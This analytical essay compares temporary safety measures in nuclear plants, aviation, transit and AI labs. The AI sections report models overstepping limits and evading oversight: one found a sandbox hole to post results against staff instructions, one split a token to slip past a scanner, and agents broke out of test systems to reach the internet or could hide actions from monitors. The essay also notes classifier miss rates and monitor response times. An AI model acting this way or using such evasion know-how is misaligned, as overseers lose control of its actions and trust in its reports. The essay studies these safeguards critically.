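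- Everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block the action. A quick first check leans towards blocking, and a slower second check re-examines whatever the first one flagged.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. After a block, the agent has to look for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system involves a person again.

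In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user.

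The table applies the measured miss rates to the 20 dangerous actions in the illustrative calculation.

| Who or what reviews the action | Share of dangerous actions let through | Number let through, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A person who approves 93% regardless of content | 93% | 18.6 |
| Anthropic's testers, on average | 86.4% | 17.3 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | About 95% | 19 |
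| Auto mode, on the commands shown to the testers | 11% | 2.2 |
| Auto mode, on the 52 real cases | 17% | 3.4 |

Keeping the human check alongside auto mode would have added very little in the test with 1,053 people. They caught six commands that auto mode missed, while auto mode caught 800 that they missed.

Other evidence for auto mode is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have preferred manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run 720 prompt injection attempts per model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded on average with approval prompts bypassed and no extra safeguards, so auto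 mode had little room to improve the result. Automated review made a larger difference in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where 19% of attempts succeeded with full access and 6% with Codex's own automatic reviewer.

### Eroded, dropped and replaced

Anthropic initially recommended the classifier mainly to people who had already switched the prompts off. It conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who checked every action carefully. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, unless users or administrators had fixed a different setting. Business customers on other plans still had to opt in at first. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

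The approval prompt weakened as a safeguard where people clicked through without reading, and users dropped it entirely in sessions they started with no checks. Where the sandbox or auto mode took over, technical protection replaced most of the prompts. This happened much faster than at Metro or in English blocks of flats, partly because each prompt interrupted a paying customer. Anthropic reports that business teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The company could also deliver the replacement as a software update, which is quicker than rewiring a railway or stripping a building.

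Manual approval is still a permanent procedure for the most serious work. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But Wu and colleagues found that developers of safety-critical systems, whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, approved actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of seven types of action.

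## Interim safeguards at AI developers in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, testing and staff access after finding faults in their models or in the systems meant to contain them. Most of the pauses ended within weeks. Much of the monitoring, staff review and restricted access that followed has no published end date, but all of it is too recent to show whether it will become permanent.

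### What the written rules require

Anthropic groups its protections against catastrophic harm into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, a model needed ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. One set of these protections made the model harder to misuse, and another made it harder to steal.

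If such a model arrived before the protections were ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that were faster or simpler to introduce but gave "the same level of assurance" as ASL-3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, had to approve the measures and share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made the same general promise to reduce the risk in the meantime.

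Anthropic's examples of interim safeguards were mostly technical. It might block some of the model's answers, switch to a weaker model for one subject, make automated monitoring more sensitive, or move the model to an isolated network. If several options were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed least for customers. If none was safe enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the risk was theft, delete it. Anthropic expected to need these stronger steps rarely.

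Anthropic's clause on interim measures specified who had to approve them and set a test for them, but it gave no time limit or review date. Anthropic did promise to re-approve its finished ASL-3 protections at least once a year.

Anthropic had a strong reason to finish the security work. Until the full ASL-3 security protections were in place, it couldn't train another model as capable as the one that needed them. But it could continue training without the full protections against misuse, so interim measures against misuse could last without delaying the next model. If an interim measure gave as much assurance as the full protection, there would be little safety reason to replace it. The NRC made a similar argument for long fire watches.

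Anthropic dropped the clause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and discloses noteworthy departures, including temporary ones, from the protections it has described. It also says it should make a "strong attempt" to keep ongoing changes from significantly increasing the risk. The policy distinguishes ongoing changes from temporary ones but doesn't define when a temporary change becomes ongoing. A departure that Anthropic kept calling temporary could therefore avoid the stricter expectation for ongoing changes.

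The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals, on which it grades itself. The roadmap could work like a repair schedule, and Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them. But it describes the goals as "not hard commitments".

The rewrite also changed the rules on pausing. Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay its work until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may also end the delay if it no longer believes it has a significant lead, in which case the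 safeguard would be dropped without the problem being fixed.

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That could be true of the total risk, but it also means a competitor's progress can end Anthropic's pause. Critics objected that Anthropic had made an unconditional promise conditional. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, says Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover, but neither statement obliges it to pause.

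OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

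That sets a condition for ending the slowdown but no end date, and OpenAI itself judges when the condition is met. After 25 days, on 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

### The measures taken in 2026

Several of the measures below involve reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. The tasks run in RL environments, which supply the tools and scoring. Two of OpenAI's measures followed a cybersecurity test in July in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

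| When in 2026 | Measure and reason | Condition for ending it | Latest known state | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments because faults were outpacing its checks | Staff repair and re-certify faulty environments | Ended after about a month | A pause, then staff review |
| Before 20 July | OpenAI paused staff access to a long-running model that had evaded restrictions | None stated | Limited access restored with monitoring, which has no stated end | A pause, then an automated monitor and user review |
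| July | OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, after the Hugging Face incident | Each type of work is shown to be safe | Many still paused on 18 August | A pause |
| July to August | OpenAI stopped RL training of its latest models meant for release, after the same incident | None stated, but it used the time to harden its systems and extend monitoring | Ended after two weeks | A pause |
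| August | OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run | Evidence that the model behaves well and the safeguards work | Restarted on 28 August, with some smaller runs still on hold on 1 September | A pause |
| July to August | Anthropic stopped cybersecurity tests after its models broke into real systems | New isolation and monitoring are in place | Running again by 31 August | A pause, then filters and human checks |
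| July to August | Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments | Manual review for some, a better filter for others | Most RL had resumed by 31 August | A pause, ended partly by staff review |
| August | OpenAI put staff on call to answer monitoring alerts | None stated | In force on 18 August | People, alerted by software |
| September | OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities | None stated | Testers first, with wider access for defenders planned | People choosing users, plus filters |
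| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one reached the internet | None known in advance, but repairs and tests came before the restart | Resumed on 1 October without internet access | A pause |

Only the measures that rely on people count as temporary procedural safeguards, so the pauses and automated filters do not. OpenAI announced its on-call rule on 18 August 2026, so the rule would count as long-term in February 2028 under the 18-month threshold used in nuclear fire protection.

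### Restoring access in stages

OpenAI's long-running model could work on a problem for hours or days. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, but the task's public instructions said to submit them to GitHub. The model followed the public instructions. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then submitted the results to GitHub.

In another case, a scanner detected an access token, a kind of password, and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, and reassembled it later.

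These incidents come from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole session, since a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. It then replayed a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since.

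OpenAI uses this case to argue for restoring access in stages. No set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a company learns more by letting a few people use it under close watch, with the option of pausing again. This argument is reasonable, because keeping the model switched off wouldn't have shown how it behaves with the new monitor, and opening it to everyone would have exposed more people to any remaining problem.

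But OpenAI designed the safeguards, ran the replay and graded the results itself. The replayed sessions didn't always reproduce the original misbehaviour, so a clean result could partly reflect chance. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have killed every program the model was allowed to stop on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out. OpenAI didn't say whether it rated the miss low-severity because the possible damage was small or because the command had failed.

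The pauses after the Hugging Face incident raise more doubt about how well a company can judge its own repairs. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had designed new network controls so that no single compromised system could give a model unauthorised internet access. It restarted its largest RL run on 28 August, but paused training again about 23 days later because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

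It's unclear whether the new controls covered that model, so the second incident doesn't prove that they failed. Still, lifting a pause is weak evidence that a company has fixed the underlying problem. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had warned in early August that a temporary pause might not be enough. Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, told Axios that researchers inside the AI companies were worried because the problem was apparently "more long-term and widespread" than they had first thought.

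The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. OpenAI said it repaired these weaknesses and that the agents had found no internet route they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

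OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the company's new approach as "building an offline world". Of the measures in the table, this comes closest to ending a pause with a permanent fix, because blocking a connection is an engineering control that doesn't depend on anyone answering an alert.

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its cybersecurity tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In the incidents that led to the pause, an outside testing company had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic's internal tests resumed with stronger isolation and a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

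Outside testers also had to agree to new working practices. They should check the sandbox's configuration before every test, confirm that the task can be solved, and tell the model exactly what it may do. Before starting, they should have the model try to escape under close human supervision. Several of these steps depend on people, but Anthropic presents them as best practice and plans to extend them beyond testing. This makes them a permanent procedure, and nobody is obliged to develop a fix that would replace them.

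Anthropic set a clearer end condition in April, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its usual job, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic didn't publish the criteria, so outsiders can't check how strict they were. But agreeing on criteria beforehand makes it harder for a manager to declare the work finished because a product is late.

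### Staff on call and manual review

OpenAI's new monitoring system first uses software to inspect the model's internal activity as it writes. Anything suspicious goes to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams.

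OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting the activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Fortune (2026) reported more firmly that the new procedures call for staff to pause the training run immediately at that point.

An hour could therefore pass before anyone stops a model, and OpenAI's long-running model took about that long to find a hole in its sandbox. The monitor might notice the first attempts, and staff might respond much faster than the limit. But as with manual actions at a nuclear plant, a time limit is useful only if it is shorter than the time the danger takes to develop.

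False alarms also take up staff time. In a hypothetical example, a company monitors a million actions a day and its system wrongly flags one in every 20,000. Staff would get 50 false alarms a day, which at 20 minutes each would take almost 17 hours to review. With one real breach a week, they would see 350 false alarms for every real breach, and they may start to assume that each new alert is false.

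Anthropic had trouble with manual review of its reinforcement learning (RL) environments. Software flagged suspect environments, but a person had to decide what to do about each one. By spring 2026 the company was creating environments faster than its systems could check them. During the April freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that rewarded cheating, and reinstated them only after repair.

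Even so, Anthropic later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, leaving faulty environments in training longer than they should have been. This resembles erosion because the reviews continued but were less effective, though the reviewers may have followed the procedure and made mistakes. Anthropic said it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Some of the environments paused in the summer were also waiting for manual review, so ending that pause depends on a process that has already missed faults.

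OpenAI gives users of its released products a similar role. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task can continue. This review has the same weakness as approval prompts for coding agents. In OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models, the task stops instead. Stopping is safer if the warning is right, but it makes false alarms more disruptive.

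OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The monitoring may also fail if a model's written reasoning doesn't match its goals. According to Fortune, research by Anthropic and others has shown that this can happen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

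OpenAI says its monitoring can't replace good alignment, meaning a model that behaves as intended. The company's goal is for future models to be so well aligned that they never trigger the safeguards. This suggests that good alignment would be the permanent fix, but a lack of alerts would be a poor test for ending the monitoring, because the monitor might be failing to detect bad behavior.

### Choosing who can use Astra's cyber abilities

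The same skills that help a defender find and repair a security flaw can help an attacker exploit it. OpenAI therefore first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, and planned to extend access to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. Everyone else gets a version with stricter limits.

Filters alone can't yet reliably separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters might have stopped some of the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could also slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

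Limiting access by user partly makes up for this. In October 2024, Anthropic described a plan to vet partners who needed its standard safeguards adjusted. It called this vetting a "compensating control", which is close to the NRC's term for a temporary safeguard. The vetting depends on people judging whether a partner is trustworthy and its project beneficial.

A permanent fix would be a model or filter that could tell defensive work from an attack, whoever was asking. OpenAI says Astra's safeguards will at first cause more friction than it "ultimately" intends, so it seems to regard at least some of them as temporary. But it has given no date or test for lifting the limits. If it decided to always restrict some abilities to approved users, the temporary limit would become permanent. That might be right, since a filter may never be able to identify an attacker who asks the same questions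 as a defender.

### Who can check

Most of the information about these measures comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic's policy calls for an outside review about once a year, but the review mainly checks whether the company followed its own procedures. A company could keep extending a temporary measure and still pass if it documented each decision to do so.

Outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports could examine the measures more closely. They are not allowed to have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish their disagreements. But Anthropic must commission a full review only in limited circumstances, such as when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request one.

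The reports can also be slow to reveal a change. Under version 3.4, a report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may appear six months later. If Anthropic weakened a protection just after the first report's cut-off date, it might not have to disclose this in a Risk Report for about seven months.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system more directly in a pilot review earlier in 2026. They found several new weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. The monitoring would still have appeared to be in force, and on-call staff would have received no alert.

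OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified the fixes. Anthropic also planned to work with METR on an independent review of its summer incidents.

Government testers can provide another check. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity testing, according to Axios. Such tests can show that a model still misbehaves, but not whether a company's staff respond to overnight alerts.

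The law may eventually give outsiders more power. GovAI reports that developers' frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But if a law only holds a company to its own framework, regulators can't enforce a time limit that the framework doesn't contain. Members of the US Congress have called for further measures since the summer's incidents, including the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

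To check whether staff follow OpenAI's on-call rule, an outsider would need to know when the monitor first detected each problem, when staff received the alert, what they decided and when the activity stopped. OpenAI's August announcement included the two 30-minute limits but no figures on how often staff had met them.

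## Why some temporary safeguards last and others end

A US airline has 10 days to repair a broken distance instrument, or 20 if it approves its own extension. After that, the aircraft normally can't fly until the instrument is fixed. Washington Metro could keep driving trains manually no matter how many of its forecasts for ending the practice it missed, and it did so for 15 and a half years. The table compares these cases with the others.

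| Safeguard | Planned end | Actual duration | Ending | Erosion | Default at expiry | Who pays for the measure | Who can compel the fix | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire watches at US nuclear plants | On repair, typically within 18 months | Over 5 years at one reactor | Replaced, dropped or still running | Yes, at one plant | Reactor keeps running | Plant owner | NRC | At each plant; national data from 2009, on long-term measures only |
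| Manual actions for fires at US nuclear plants | None at first, then March 2009 | Since 1981 at some plants | Many adopted, some replaced | Unknown | Reactor keeps running, with possible enforcement | Plant owner | NRC | No national register |
| Deferred repairs on airliners | 3, 10 or 120 days for most items | No industry-wide figures | No industry-wide figures | Improper deferrals at one airline | Aircraft stays on the ground | Airline | FAA or another national authority | At each airline |
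| Pilot procedure for the 737 MAX | July 2019 (forecast) | 4 months until the grounding | Replaced 2 years after it began | Unknown | None set | Airlines | FAA | One public directive |
| Manual driving on Washington Metro | Up to 2 years (forecast) | 15 years 6 months on the Red Line | Replaced | At least one operator broke the rule | Trains keep running | Metro and its passengers | NTSB could only recommend it | Not needed for a single measure |
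| Waking watches in England | On completion of repairs | Unknown for most buildings | An interim alarm in many buildings, with repairs still due | Unknown | Patrol continues | Mostly leaseholders | Local authorities, with stronger powers planned | London counted buildings, not durations |
| Google's blocked photo labels | None | At least 8 years | Adopted | Not applicable to software | Block continues | Google, at almost no cost | Nobody | None public |
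| Approval prompts in Claude Code | None | The default for many customers until August 2026 | Partly replaced, partly dropped | Yes, within weeks | Prompts continue | Users, in time | Nobody | Usage logs |
| OpenAI's limits on Astra's cyber abilities | None stated | Since September 2026 | None known | Unknown | None stated | OpenAI and the users it excludes | No clear outside power | None public |

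Some rows cover thousands of measures and others just one, so an average duration would mean little. Deferred repairs on airliners are the only case where operation stops unless somebody acts. But these limits are only what the rules allow, and airlines may take longer in practice.

### How people get used to a defect

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber-like O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. For years, NASA had been finding damaged O-rings after flights. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes how she worked out why the flights continued, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews with the people involved.

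Vaughan expected to find misconduct, because a presidential commission had reported that managers broke NASA's rules, but when she examined the three most controversial cases, she found that the managers had followed the rules in all of them. In 1985, after a flight with extensive O-ring damage, managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters. The booster project manager then waived it before each remaining flight that year, without fixing the joint. A NASA waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review, much like a properly approved extension of a fire watch, but the commission thought he had ignored the constraint.

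After a flight, engineers treated unexpected damage as a possible danger, then analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first of these decisions set a numerical standard for how much damage was tolerable. When the next flight succeeded, the standard became a precedent, and accepting slightly more damage was a small step. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers also tried remedies such as extra putty, and that each safe return seemed to confirm that these worked.

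Meanwhile, NASA kept postponing the permanent fix and spent its limited money on problems it considered more serious. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes, because if they failed, an expensive reusable booster sank. He said that with the joints, "we were just eroding O-rings", which had no serious economic consequences. Vaughan found a similar history behind the foam debris that destroyed the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

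*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) offers a more general theory of where the pressure comes from. Managers steer work away from anything that might bankrupt the company, and staff steer it away from an unbearable workload. Both pressures push the work towards the limit of what is safe. People try small variations every day, and they tend to keep the ones that save money or effort.

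In a system with several layers of protection, nobody may notice this drift. If a fire patrol skips a room, usually nothing happens, because fires are rare and the plant still has its detectors and fire brigade. The people in charge of each layer can let it weaken without seeing that the others have weakened too. Rasmussen drew partly on court reports about disasters including the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. In the ferry case, people in different parts of the business had each tried to cut costs in their own work, and their decisions together created the conditions for the accident. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. It supports the logic of the theory but can't show how often real organisations behave this way.

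In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters mistakenly shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Snook's *Friendly Fire* attributes the accident partly to "practical drift", in which what people do gradually departs from the written procedure. ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* summarises his model in four stages. An organisation designs rules for situations where its groups depend closely on each other. People follow the rules at first, even when their groups work mostly apart, but then adapt them to their own tasks. The danger comes when the groups suddenly depend on each other again and their adapted practices no longer fit together.

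The same accident involved something close to a temporary safeguard. The helicopters lacked the fighters' new anti-jamming radios, so their crews stayed on a separate frequency, and the commander later testified that staff had presented this to him as a safety measure. Leveson, Allen and Storey point out in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that nobody had coordinated this arrangement with the fighters' orders. Those orders required fighter pilots to switch radio mode when talking to several types of aircraft without the new radios, but did not list these helicopters. Helicopter pilots had complained six months before the accident that they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighters, but they got new radios only after the accident.

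### Nurses who fixed the moment and left the cause

For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) observed 26 nurses doing ordinary work at nine hospitals for 239 hours. They chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing. They recorded 194 failures, of which 28 were errors and 166 were "problems", such as missing medicines, supplies or information.

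In Tucker and Edmondson's study, nurses responded to 93% of problems by doing only what was necessary to continue caring for the patient. The other 7% of responses dealt with the cause, and even telling the department responsible counted as doing so. *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, an article from the medication safety organisation ISMP, reports only one instance in which anybody changed the system to make the problem less likely to recur.

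One nurse ran out of clean bed linen on a night shift, walked to another unit and took several sets, including some for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen, and whoever was supposed to deliver it didn't learn of the shortage. Coping with avoidable failures took an average of 33 minutes out of each eight-hour shift.

The nurses were diligent. Nine of the ten observed for a full shift stayed on afterwards without pay, for 45 minutes on average. Tucker and Edmondson blame a lack of spare time, a professional norm of solving problems alone, and managers who were rarely around to help. About 70% of the 12 nurses they interviewed thought their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions on their own. Many also enjoyed working around obstacles, which gave them even less reason to report them.

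The study is limited because about a third of the observation took place in one unit of one small hospital, and a nurse might have raised a problem later, when nobody was watching. These workarounds also lasted minutes, so the 93% isn't an estimate of how many formal safeguards become permanent. But the study does suggest why a safeguard that works well can outlast its purpose. The people carrying it out handle the problem themselves, so the people who could fix the cause may never feel pressure to do so.

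### Hindsight and useful adaptations

After an accident, investigators nearly always find that somebody departed from a procedure. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, Dekker (2003) argues that safe operations may involve just as many departures. An investigator who studies only accidents can't tell whether the departures caused them or are simply how people work. Hollnagel and Macleod, in *The imperfections of accident analysis*, argue that deciding on a cause is a psychological process that can never be entirely free of bias. Reiman and Rollenhagen discuss how investigators' assumptions influence what they find.

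The Challenger commission, for example, quoted a 1977 memo as calling the booster design "unacceptable". Vaughan found the original memo, which said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable and listed several changes that would make it safe. The technician who wrote the memo later helped make those changes.

Vaughan's research also partly supports Dekker's objection. She found the words "acceptable risk" in the paperwork for other shuttle parts too, which shows that accepting known flaws was routine at NASA. But most of the more than 700 parts that NASA put in the same failure-severity category as the boosters never destroyed a shuttle, so the routine alone can't explain why the O-rings failed.

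The objection is most serious for Snook, who studied one accident, and for Rasmussen's examples of disasters. It also applies to the table, because the published cases are mostly ones in which something went wrong or took a very long time. It hardly affects the hospital study, because the researchers didn't choose the nurses by what happened to their patients.

Dekker also argues that adapting a procedure can be a skill. Aircraft mechanics often lack the right part or enough time, and their informal methods keep aircraft flying. On a Swissair flight near Halifax, Canada, in 1998, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly after smoke entered the cockpit, but the captain insisted on working through the checklists. The aircraft crashed, killing all 229 people. Nobody can be sure that a faster descent would have saved them, as Dekker partly acknowledges. He also picked this case because it ended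 badly, a practice he criticises in others. His better example is aircraft carriers, whose crews have a remarkable safety record even though they write down little of what they do.

Some departures from a temporary safeguard may improve it. Experienced users of Claude Code, for example, relied less on approving each step and more on interrupting the agent. But it is hard to tell an improvement from a shortcut that hasn't gone wrong yet. A team could do so by writing down the new practice and testing it against the danger it is meant to catch, as Anthropic did when it showed testers a dangerous command. Months without an accident are much weaker evidence, because there might have been none under the original procedure either.

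### When waiting is cheaper than fixing

Even an organisation that never gets used to a defect may have a financial reason to leave it. Suppose a safeguard costs its owner c a year and a permanent fix costs K. The owner discounts future payments at a rate r, so money due next year matters slightly less than money due today. Paying c at the end of every year forever is then worth c/r today:

c/(1 + r) + c/(1 + r)² + c/(1 + r)³ + … = c/r

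An owner who bears only the cost of the safeguard prefers it to the fix when the safeguard's annual cost (c) is less than the discount rate (r) times the cost of the fix (K). If the fix costs 10 million and the discount rate is 7%, the threshold is 700,000 a year, which is also what the owner saves by postponing the fix for a year. An owner paying 300,000 a year for patrols therefore gains 400,000 by waiting, and will face the same choice next year.

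The calculation leaves out harm to other people. If the defect adds an expected 500,000 a year in harm to workers or neighbours, the full cost of waiting is 800,000 a year and the fix is worth making. But the owner pays only 300,000 of that, so still prefers to wait.

The next table shows how different policies would affect that owner.

| Policy | The owner prefers to wait if c is below | What the owner paying 300,000 does |
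|---|---|---|
| None | 700,000 | Waits indefinitely |
| Fine of 200,000 for each year without a fix | 500,000 | Waits indefinitely |
| Fine of 500,000 for each year without a fix | 200,000 | Fixes the defect now |
| Subsidy of 4 million towards the fix | 420,000 | Waits indefinitely |
| Subsidy of 6 million towards the fix | 280,000 | Fixes the defect now |
| Shutdown after three years, costing 5 million a year | 700,000 until the deadline | Waits three years, then fixes the defect |
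| Somebody else pays 90% of the safeguard's cost | 7 million | Waits indefinitely |

A fine or subsidy that is too small changes nothing, and an owner who expects a subsidy next year has a new reason to wait. The deadline leaves the threshold for waiting unchanged but limits how long the owner can wait, provided that missing it is expensive. If the penalty after three years were a fine of 100,000 a year, the owner would pay 400,000 a year in total and still wait.

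English waking watches, which leaseholders usually paid for, fit the last row. The average government grant for an alarm was £89,500. At 7%, an alarm at that price would be worth buying if it saved more than about £6,300 a year. The median patrol cost more than 20 times that a year, yet many building owners kept their patrols.

When one safeguard covers several defects, a plant can also have less reason to repair any one of them. At a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, one person patrolling a nuclear plant around the clock costs $438,000 a year. If that person checks eight faulty seals on the same round, repairing one saves almost nothing, because the patrol has to continue until all eight are repaired. This may help explain why a plant would keep patrolling for years past seals it knew how to replace, though confirming it would require the plant's accounts.

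### Five explanations compared with the cases

A temporary safeguard sometimes lasts because nobody has a fix ready, but that can explain its first years better than its last ones. Metro had no fix ready in 2009, yet manual driving on the Red Line continued for most of the decade after Metro had rebuilt the line's signals. Nuclear plants also knew how to replace a faulty seal.

Disputes over the fix explain more of the nuclear record. The NRC's leniency over short circuits lasted more than 14 years while it and the industry argued about what plants had to protect against. Such a dispute can also end without a repair, as it did where the NRC approved manual actions. Disputes don't explain the Metro case, where everyone agreed that the faulty circuits had to be removed.

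Temporary safeguards may last when they place little burden on whoever can order the fix. Google's block on photo labels costs the company almost nothing. Waking watches also fit this explanation, despite being so expensive, because building owners could pass on the bill for patrols. Similarly, passengers bore much of the burden of Metro's slower trains. Claude Code's prompts, by contrast, annoyed paying customers, so Anthropic itself had a reason to replace them.

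The airline rules suggest that deadlines matter, but airlines and nuclear plants differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to prove it. US reactors allow a closer comparison because the same plant operates both with and without fixed time limits. There, a temporary safeguard can remove the deadline that would have forced a repair. Assigning a person to open the broken valve by hand lifted the 72-hour limit and let the plant wait 14 months to replace the motor.

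The March 2009 deadline for manual actions put little pressure on plants to stop relying on them, because plants could meet it by applying for an exemption. When companies can meet a deadline either by making the repair or by making the temporary safeguard permanent, they will tend to choose whichever is cheaper.

The best explanation for Metro's later years of manual driving is that it had lost the ability to return to normal. The loss of experienced staff and the conflict with newer safety rules arose only after Metro switched to manual driving, and then made it last longer. Google's block may also become harder to lift, because it hides any improvement in the software.

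Nine cases are too few to show how much each explanation contributes, and in most of them several apply at once. What happens at the deadline and who bears the burden of waiting seem to matter more than how difficult the repair is. Start and end dates for ordinary safeguards that nobody has written about could change that ranking.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers can update software much faster than Metro could replace circuits. This removes one cause of delay but doesn't give anyone a reason to act. Google could have updated its photo app at any time in the eight years after it blocked the label, though a proper fix also needed research and testing.

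Developers often replace a model within months, which might seem to put a natural limit on any safeguard attached to it. The cost calculation suggests otherwise. If a safeguard will be needed for only N more years, the owner prefers it to the fix when c is below:

r × K / (1 − (1 + r)^−N)

With the same 10 million fix and 7% discount rate, the threshold is about 1.4 million a year if the safeguard has ten years left, and 10.7 million if it has one. A manager who budgets for one model at a time will therefore almost never pay for the fix. If each new model needs the same safeguard, the company will pay for it indefinitely, and the threshold should be 700,000 a year. The company could correct this by comparing the cost of the fix with the safeguard's total cost across all the models that would use it.

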